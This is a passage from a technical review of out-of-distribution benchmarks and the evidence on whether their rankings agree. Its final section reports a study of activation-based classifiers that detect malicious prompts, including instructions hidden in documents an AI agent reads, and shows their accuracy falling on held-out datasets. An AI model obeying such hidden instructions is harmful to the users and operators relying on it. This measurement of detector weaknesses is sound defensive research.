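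Inferring misspecification from the line is riskier than it looks from the algebra, because the inference depends on which models are in the collection. Suppose p is 60%, so that the spurious feature does harm, and every model follows it on half the inputs. The models differ only in how accurately they read the stable feature, and one that reads it with accuracy r scores 45 + r/2 in-distribution and 30 + r/2 out-of-distribution. They all lie on a perfect line with a slope of 1, although the best of them would gain 7.5 points out-of-distribution by dropping the spurious feature. The line is therefore evidence of misspecification only if the models differ in how much they rely on that feature, and networks trained similarly may not differ enough.

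Teney and colleagues make a similar complaint about *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark built to contain spurious correlations. *Spawrious* reports no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but all of its models were tuned for ID accuracy and scored 98% to 99%, so there was almost no variation from which to detect a correlation.

The absence of a line is weak evidence by itself, because it can result from noisy labels, a test set with few independent examples, or a shift so severe that every model performs poorly.

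### Which benchmarks fail

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, and few are well-specified, according to the paper's latest abstract. The table shows how individual datasets fare on the same test, using correlations published by Miller and colleagues and by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Both papers used a scale similar to log-odds.

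| Dataset and test data | Correlation of ID and OOD accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, later years | 0.99 | Miller and colleagues |
| iWildCam2020, new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.94 | Miller and colleagues |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 0.95 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 0.89 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
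| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 0.99 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 0.80 | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Camelyon17, official test hospital | 0.63 | Miller and colleagues |

By this standard, nearly all of these benchmarks are misspecified as tests of spurious correlations. Colored MNIST is well specified because its designers reversed the link between colour and label. Waterbirds is probably well specified too when scored by worst-group accuracy, since Teney and colleagues found a clear trade-off in that case.

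Whether Camelyon17 is well specified or misspecified depends on which hospital is held out. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues held out two hospitals, with 129,838 and 146,722 patches. Both have far more patches than the official validation or test hospital, so they must be two of the three that WILDS uses for training. Their strong correlations therefore don't contradict the weak one on the official test.

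The figure for CivilComments should also be read with care, because it concerns average accuracy, while WILDS scores models by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo's team did find spurious correlations to be a concern in this dataset. That finding is consistent with the figure if average accuracy hides the effect of those correlations.

### Advice for new benchmarks

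Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging scores over datasets, and choose models by a criterion that reflects the intended use. The advice on averaging matters for DomainBed because researchers usually report a single mean over its datasets. If a method that avoids spurious features gained a lot on Colored MNIST but lost a little on each of the other six datasets, the mean could barely change.

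For new datasets, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change real data without anyone designing the change. A pandemic alters which patients come to hospital and how staff examine them, so it can break a correlation that had held for years. Such a test would be realistic and could satisfy the conditions. But it may conflict with the WILDS requirement that the training data contain something a method could learn from. Colored MNIST meets that requirement because the strength of the colour correlation differs between its two training domains, whereas records from before a pandemic may contain nothing similar for a method to learn from.

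Specialised methods don't necessarily beat ERM, even when the shift is well specified. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested these methods on clinical data with artificial spurious correlations. They beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained without the added correlation. Misspecified benchmarks may explain part of ERM's strong record, but the weakness of the specialised methods also explains some of it.

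### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that a benchmark with a strong overall line could still contain groups of examples on which better ID models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such groups. It starts with many models trained on the ID data and records whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly. It then gives every OOD example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

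corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The first term lowers the correlation across models, and the second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size S. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S, using between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal.

The table gives the largest subset with a reversal for each dataset. OODSelect minimises Pearson's correlation. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranking of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

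| Dataset | Largest subset | Share of OOD data | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

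Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that outliers don't change their conclusions. That is true for most datasets, but for hospital 5 and PACS the ranking still points the other way, so a minority of models probably produces the reversal.

In the most striking case, models learned from four public collections of chest X-rays to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from those with none. The OOD test set was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85 on the whole test set but −0.99 on a selected subset of 30,000 images. The negative correlation weakened as the subset grew, and was about zero by 60,000 images.

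The subset also differs in content from the full test set. The share of images labelled "no finding" is almost the same (39% against 38%), so a change in label frequencies doesn't explain the reversal. But the share recorded as "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the lining of the lungs, is 68% instead of 61%, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differ significantly. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. The seven-point difference in prevalence is indirect evidence for this. Plotting ID accuracy against accuracy on all the patients with each condition would test it directly.

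### Could the selection create the effect?

OODSelect looks for examples that produce a negative correlation, so finding such a correlation is not surprising. Even if no spurious feature existed, the better models would by chance misclassify some images that the weaker models get right, and a search over thousands of images would collect them.

The main safeguard is to use different models for the search and the final measurement. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected examples with 60% of the models, tuned the procedure on 20% and reported correlations for the remaining 20%. Mistakes that one set of models makes by chance should not recur in another. The separate models may still share an architecture, so the researchers also searched with some network families and measured on others. The reversal became weaker but did not disappear, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

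Wrong labels are harder to rule out, because their effect remains when different models are tested. If an image of a healthy lung is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to recognise the lung as healthy and be marked wrong. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a similar test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, with 1,000 images chosen so that as models improve from 60% to 80% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, their accuracy on these images falls by about 20 points. The paper stresses that the images are correctly labelled, since mislabelled ones would give a negative correlation anyway.

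Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues address label noise and general difficulty by comparing their subsets with the images that models misclassify most often. These hardest images mostly show a correlation near zero, but for many of the smaller selections it is exactly 0.00, presumably because nearly every model misclassified nearly every image, leaving no variation to correlate. In some larger selections the correlation turns negative, reaching −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5. Difficulty or bad labels may therefore account for part of the effect.

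A side experiment with zero-shot vision-language models gives better evidence against bad labels as the explanation. The models' accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If the labels were simply wrong, the models with higher ID accuracy should have scored lower on these subsets too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally new or equally familiar to them.

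The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Suppose that, on 100 test images, switching from a weaker model to a better one lowers accuracy by 30 points on 20 images, raises it by 10 points on 50, and raises it by 40 points on the other 30. Accuracy rises by 11 points overall but falls by about 1.4 points on the first two groups combined. A search could therefore find a reversal on 70% of the images when the better model is worse on only 20%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't establish this, because they show only a downward trend in average accuracy over a subset of that size, which can include many patients whom the better models serve well.

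The controls don't test whether the pattern extends to new examples, since the researchers held out models but report no held-out images. A hospital can't use a list of 55,000 old X-rays to decide which new patients are at risk, so it would need a description of the group. For Terra Incognita, the selected photos seem to include hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones show bobcats centred in daylight. When the researchers asked language models to describe the subsets, the answers were less helpful. One description for VLCS, a set of everyday photos, was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers call the approach inconsistent.

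### What WILDS set out to measure

WILDS can be defended against the charge of misspecification on the grounds that it was never a test of spurious correlations in particular. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which a realistic shift substantially lowers performance, whatever the cause. A dataset can meet that criterion and still fail the test for accuracy on the line. FMoW is an example because, as *Spawrious* notes, its test images don't reverse the correlations in the training data. The same paper describes DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, as a suite for domain generalisation rather than spurious correlations.

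Several of the older datasets also have hardly any spurious correlation for a shift to reverse. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that in standard domain-generalisation benchmarks such as VLCS, the style of a domain doesn't predict the class. A model may use style together with content, but it can't do well on style alone, whereas in Waterbirds it can do well on the background alone.

Real shifts can also lower accuracy for reasons other than spurious correlations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse out of distribution. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) offers one explanation. In its linear model, OOD error is high when there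 are fewer training domains than independent ways for domains to differ. Camelyon17 may well meet this condition, since it has only three training hospitals.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* also questions the assumption that a model should use only features that are the same in every domain. In some real applications, a model needs features that vary between domains to predict well. The habitat behind an animal, for example, differs from camera to camera but indicates which species are likely. If a model that uses habitat does better at new cameras, its higher benchmark score is justified.

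This reply supports using WILDS to measure performance under realistic shifts, but it doesn't support every use that researchers have made of the benchmark. For example, IRM's failure to beat ERM on FMoW is weak evidence of whether IRM removes spurious correlations, because relying on them may not lower a model's score on FMoW. A good average score also doesn't show that a spurious feature is harmless. The model that looks for chest tubes could do well overall at a new hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Detecting these errors requires a test set that records who had a tube, and neither a realistic split by hospital nor a correlation across models provides that information.

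## Whether shift benchmarks agree with one another

Waterbirds can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, but FMoW mostly cannot, so methods may well rank differently on the two. This is a problem for developers, who have to choose a method based on someone else's benchmark. Among ImageNet models, gains on synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones. Comparisons across whole datasets also show a lot of disagreement, although some of it may be noise.

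### How well the rankings match

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on 12 datasets with subpopulation shift, training more than 10,000 models to do so. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) uses the published worst-group accuracies to calculate how closely the methods' results agree between each pair of datasets.

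| Pair of datasets | Correlation across methods |
|---|---|
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and MultiNLI (contradictory sentences) | 0.50 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 |
| Waterbirds and ImageNetBG (nine broad ImageNet classes with typical backgrounds) | −0.22 |

DFR trains a network normally, then retrains only its final layer on balanced data. It was the best method on Waterbirds but came second to last on NICO++. Bell and colleagues rule out saturation as the cause because the methods' scores were about equally spread out on the two datasets.

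These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only about 20 methods. The 95% interval for a value of 0.38 is roughly −0.1 to 0.7, and for −0.15 it is about −0.6 to 0.3, so Waterbirds may not agree with CelebA any better than with NICO++. The result for DFR also depends on the set-up. When Yang and colleagues ran the methods without any group labels, DFR came first on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). Across the 17 methods in that comparison, the correlation between the two datasets is 0.39 with DFR and −0.12 without it.

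NICO++ is noisy when methods are scored on their worst group. It has 60 classes in six contexts, so its 17,483 test images average fewer than 50 per group. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. Three runs on a group of 15 images would give these averages if the methods got 15, 16 and 17 answers right out of 45. If the worst group is that small, each score differs from the next by one correct answer in one run.

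Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets, but they had scores for only four methods. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

The agreement between CelebA and CivilComments is too strong to be chance, and it is surprising because one contains face photos and the other online comments. If the weaker correlations are also real, they have two possible explanations. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, in which case researchers should drop them and trust the rest. Or robustness may be several abilities, in which case even sound benchmarks will disagree and no single score can represent all of those abilities.

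### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues start with the first reading. They examined eight of the datasets with 22 methods and set three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** an ordinary model does much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

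The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, which penalises reliance on the spurious feature. They then compare how well the two explain the labels of the worst test group:

K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model) ].

A high K means the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. In a check of this measure, blurring the backgrounds of Waterbirds with noise made the misleading feature less useful, and K fell. Convergent validity is the rate at which a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows.

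They also built two datasets knowing whether each should be valid. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so it should be as valid as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants groups its photos by continent, which a network can hardly detect, so it should be invalid.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
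| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

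(The spreads are standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points.)

ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but not the third. The two purpose-built datasets give the expected results, which is the best evidence that the procedure works.

The verdicts on individual benchmarks are less secure. ImageNetBG has no labels for its backgrounds, so this comparison uses its nine classes as the groups, and the test cannot measure whether models rely on the backgrounds. Bell and colleagues warn that K isn't comparable between image and language networks, but only two of the benchmarks consist of text, so MultiNLI's score for convergent validity seems to depend on that comparison. They also set no explicit thresholds. MetaShift passes with a 3.0-point spread between methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2.

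Bell and colleagues don't blame the makers of MultiNLI, who never meant it to test for spurious correlations. Their criticism concerns what researchers use the dataset for, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a similar one.

### Are Waterbirds and CelebA saturated?

A benchmark can meet these requirements and still be too easy. *Spawrious* argues that this is a problem with Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most used tests of spurious correlations. It cites a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for Group DRO and earlier work in which simply balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty.

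The evidence for saturation is mixed. Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1% without group labels by balancing the classes. That is over halfway to 87.8%, the best score Bell and colleagues obtained with group labels. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes only raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 70.0%. Methods still differ by several points on both datasets. It seems that the best methods are near the ceiling when they have group labels, and that both datasets can still expose a weak method.

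Both are also simple, with two classes and one misleading feature each. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) found that, for a given number of groups, having more classes makes it harder to improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) adds that real images tend to contain several shortcuts, and that reducing a model's reliance on one could increase its reliance on another. Its UrbanCars dataset therefore puts two misleading cues in each image. Bell and colleagues separately argue that nobody should use the CelebA task as a benchmark, because it links hair colour to a binary gender that annotators assigned by appearance, and they think this could harm people who don't fit those categories.

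*Spawrious* offers a harder replacement, with 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training domain and 87% in the other. In the test set, each breed appears against another breed's usual background. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share a different pair, and the test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. Every breed has the same number of images, so balancing the classes cannot help.

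Six methods, tuned in the same way as in DomainBed, had the following average accuracies over three levels of difficulty in each version.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 |

On *Spawrious*, CORAL beats ERM by more than seven points with either network, whereas on WILDS it was usually worse than ERM. Group DRO did best on CivilComments but gains little on *Spawrious*. MMD-AAE, which uses an autoencoder to match features across domains, drops from first place to a tie for last with the larger network. The best method on *Spawrious* therefore depends on the network, and knowing it would not have helped anyone choose a method for most of WILDS.

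*Spawrious* probably favors the alternatives to ERM somewhat. It chose its final combinations of breeds and backgrounds partly by how badly an ERM model did on them, so combinations on which ERM did badly by chance were more likely to be selected.

### Which kinds of subpopulation shift methods can handle

The second reading, that robustness is several abilities, predicts that a method's success should depend on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues tested this by dividing subpopulation shift into four types. They treat each input x as a set of core features, such as the shape of a bird, plus attributes a that don't define the label, such as the background. By Bayes' rule,

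P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y).

The first factor is the reliable evidence and is assumed to stay the same. The second can mislead a model when attributes and labels are correlated in training, and the third can mislead it when some labels are rare.

Yang and colleagues then trained a network's features and its final layer separately, balancing the training data for one or the other. The last two columns show the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

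| Type of shift | What is wrong with the training data | Balancing the final layer | Balancing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but won't at test | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

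The comparison of published methods gave similar results. Methods consistently improved on ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, hardly improved on it under attribute imbalance, and tended to do worse under attribute generalisation. A plausible explanation is that under spurious correlation and class imbalance, an ordinary network already learns the useful features but weights them badly. A new final layer can correct the weights, but it can't supply features for something the network has never seen.

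Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe "no progress" on attribute generalisation. Eight of the 16 methods beat ERM on Living17, which comes from a benchmark designed to test unseen attributes, by up to 5.4 points, but only two did on NICO++, where some groups have no training images.

These results help explain ERM's record on WILDS. The alternatives clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, and the other nine datasets all involve new domains, a setting close to attribute generalisation.

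A single dataset can also rank models differently depending on the metric. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong in the worst case. A model that predicts disease more readily will detect more of the sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms. Which model is more robust depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

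### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws a simpler distinction that also covers domain generalisation. In diversity shift, the test data contain features that the training data lack, such as a new drawing style. In correlation shift, the same features occur in both, but their link with the label changes.

Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and let z stand for features that don't determine the label. Let S be the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the set of values that occur in both. The two quantities are

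D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

D_div and D_cor each lie between 0 and 1. Colour is the only such feature in Colored MNIST. Red and green occur in both the training and test sets, so D_div is 0. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test data, so if the colours are equally common, D_cor is 0.75. If every test image were blue instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

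For real images nobody has a list of the relevant features. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell training images from test images, and estimate p and q from the features it learns. Most datasets turn out to have mainly one kind of shift:

- **Mainly diversity shift:** PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the WILDS version of Camelyon17.
- **Mainly correlation shift:** Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO, a set of photos in varied contexts that is separate from NICO++.

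Surprisingly, the method detects a fair amount of correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, though their photos look very similar. This could partly explain why accuracy drops on ImageNetV2.

Ye and colleagues then tested ERM and 15 other algorithms. Most beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. On the diversity group, each algorithm gained a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM and lost a point for every dataset on which it did worse. Only three finished above zero, including RSC, the feature-suppressing method. IRM and Group DRO both finished at −1.

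The two categories don't remove all of the disagreement. Ten of the 15 algorithms beat ERM on Camelyon17, all by less than one percentage point, but only RSC beat it on Terra Incognita, although both datasets have mainly diversity shift. ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, compared with 70.3% in the original WILDS experiments. The two set-ups must therefore differ in some important way, and small differences between algorithms in one may not carry over to the other.

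Researchers still distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created diversity shifts in 40 tabular regression datasets by cutting a connected region out of the training data and testing on it. Their model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features, lost less accuracy on average than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. But the better model varied a lot between datasets. On one, the smooth model explained 71% of the variation in the missing region and LightGBM explained 5%. On another, the smooth model explained 12% and LightGBM 47%, and on two others the smooth model's predictions were wildly wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues left correlation shift for later work, so their result is not evidence that the smooth model would have the same advantage there.

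### The strength of the shift

Even two tests of the same kind of shift may disagree if one is more severe. Most benchmarks, including WILDS, fix the severity of each shift, and ImageNet-C usually averages over five levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten increasing levels of pixel noise to MNIST digits, trained models on clean and very slightly noisy images, and tested them at each level separately. They compared ERM with more than 20 other algorithms and tried 20 combinations of settings and starting weights.

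The table shows how the models that did best at level 4 coped with level 6.

| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 54.8 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 93.2 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 26.6 |
| VREx (evens out the error across domains) | 90.1 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 76.5 |

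Two models with nearly the same accuracy at one level can differ widely at a slightly higher level. With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling differ by 0.4 points at level 4 and by almost 22 points at level 6. Li and colleagues traced one such difference to the features the models used. ERM relied on small local details, which noise soon destroys, while a more robust method relied on the overall shape of the digit.

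The ranking of methods is more stable than this suggests. Across the nine methods for which Li and colleagues give scores, the rank correlation between levels 4 and 6 is 0.93 for the small network and about 0.8 for ResNet-50. The order changes over a wider range of levels, and some methods that beat ERM under heavy noise lose to it under light noise. But switching networks changes the ranking much more. At level 4, the rank correlation between the small network and ResNet-50 is about −0.5, so methods that rank high with one tend to rank low with the other.

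Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. Training on very noisy digits helped at every lower level of noise, but training on digits rotated by a large angle sometimes made models worse on slightly rotated ones. A likely reason is that a network still has to recognise a noisy digit by its shape, whereas training on a digit turned by 80 degrees does little to help it recognise one turned by 10.

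Pretraining didn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues fitted a new final layer to CLIP's features, it recognised clean digits about as well as a network trained from scratch, but the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind under the lightest noise. On strongly rotated digits, pretrained networks did much better than those trained from scratch. These are toy datasets, and a developer would rarely freeze the whole network, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The change in the models' ranking is still a good reason to report each level of severity separately.

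### Choosing the benchmark most like one's own problem

If faulty benchmarks cause the disagreement, a developer should drop them and use the method with the best average on the rest. If robustness is instead several abilities, the developer should look for the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand. Bell and colleagues take the second approach and recommend calculating K for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that does best on it.

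They tested the advice by treating each dataset in turn as the developer's problem. They also included Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from different parts of the world. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the method each rule selects.

| Developer's dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
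| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Relying on the nearest benchmark gives the best result, or ties for it, on five of the eight datasets, which Bell and colleagues take as support for their advice. But on average it does half a point worse than dropping the invalid benchmarks. The whole deficit comes from MetaShift, whose nearest neighbour was Colored MNIST. Their values of K are 0.18 and 0.80, so they were not very similar, and coloured digits have little in common with photos of cats and dogs. With so few benchmarks to choose from, even the nearest one may be very different.

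K also captures only one kind of similarity, which is how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty. It does not account for new kinds of input, the severity of the shift or the type of network, and it requires group labels, which a developer may not have. K was low for Dollar Street, which suggests that methods for removing spurious correlations are poorly suited to improving recognition of objects from poorly served regions. This is arguably more useful than knowing which of those methods is best, since the three choices differ by only 0.6 points.

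The differences between the rules are small partly because the benchmarks agree to some extent. Group DRO and three simple ways of rebalancing the data had high and fairly steady worst-group accuracy across Bell and colleagues' benchmarks, so any of the four is a reasonable first choice for a developer who has group labels and knows the spurious correlation. Developers have no comparable default for new kinds of input. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, note that the best models are close to saturating ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R but remain brittle in practice. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs therefore has little choice but to collect some and test on them.

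## Shift tests for language models

Finding unfamiliar inputs to test on is harder with a large language model, because people outside the company that trained it usually can't tell what is unfamiliar to it. In the notation of WILDS, a test domain d is new if its weight in the training data, q_d^train, is zero. Koh and colleagues could guarantee this for the data they split because they chose the training set themselves. But a language model goes through at least two rounds of training. It first learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the web, and developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. A domain is new to the finished model only if

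q_d^pretrain = 0 and q_d^fine-tune = 0.

Researchers who fine-tune the model themselves can guarantee the second condition, but they can rarely check the first because the pretraining data are usually secret, unlike the LAION images used in the CLIP experiments.

### Early pairs of ID and OOD datasets

The first broad benchmarks for language paired existing datasets. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training sets of GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks, and added 15 OOD test sets across eight tasks. For example, a model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews also had to judge product reviews. The 19 fine-tuned models lost 20.05% of their ID score on average. People lost about 8% on the same change of test sets, so part of the models' drop probably comes from harder or differently labelled examples.

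In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that many such pairs of training and test datasets were too alike. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one large and varied in-distribution (ID) dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets from different sources. When a source offered several candidates, they preferred the dataset on which a model trained on the ID data did worst. For example, after training on Amazon reviews, T5, a fairly small model, scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and 47.4% on DynaSent, so BOSS includes DynaSent and leaves out IMDb. But some of DynaSent's sentences were written to fool models, so the drop reflects deliberate difficulty as well as a new source.

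BOSS also shows that the labels "ID" and "OOD" lose their meaning for larger models. With a few Amazon reviews in its prompt, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 87.8% on Amazon and 77.2% on DynaSent. It looks far more robust than T5, but it was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, and its pretraining data may have included DynaSent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that the only confirmed shift for such models is a shift over time, which requires test data released after the pretraining data were collected.

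### Distance from a known training set

Researchers can also measure shift from the data used in a later stage of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* for reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct final answers. They had found that the usual split between training and test questions was almost uninformative. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% on the MATH benchmark after training on the benchmark's training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions themselves. The difference was less than one point on all four benchmarks in the main experiment. This training may mostly bring out skills the model already has, so the choice of questions matters little.

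They then gathered 44,785 problems, trained models on 2,000 that were close together in meaning, and sorted the rest by distance from the centre of those 2,000. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after this training.

| Distance from the training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
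| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Comparing each model's scores before and after training makes it less likely that the decline only reflects distant problems being harder. But each group has only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline in both models is good evidence that the benefit of training fades with distance, but weaker evidence that training did harm.

### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

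*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) adapts the held-out domains of WILDS and DomainBed to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in emails or documents that an AI agent reads. The classifiers are linear models that take a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin compiled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two closely related datasets, and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

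The metric is AUC, also called AUROC, which was used earlier for tumour patches. It is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test prompts, for a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B | AUC |
|---|---|
| New prompts from six of the training datasets | 0.997 |
| Random fifths of all the data, held out in turn | 0.996 |
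| Whole datasets, held out in turn | 0.912 |

The classifier ranks 0.3% of pairs wrongly in the first row and 8.8% in the last. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, because both cover all the datasets. The third row may slightly overstate the loss, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ slightly. Across four language models, the gap in AUC between the last two procedures ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

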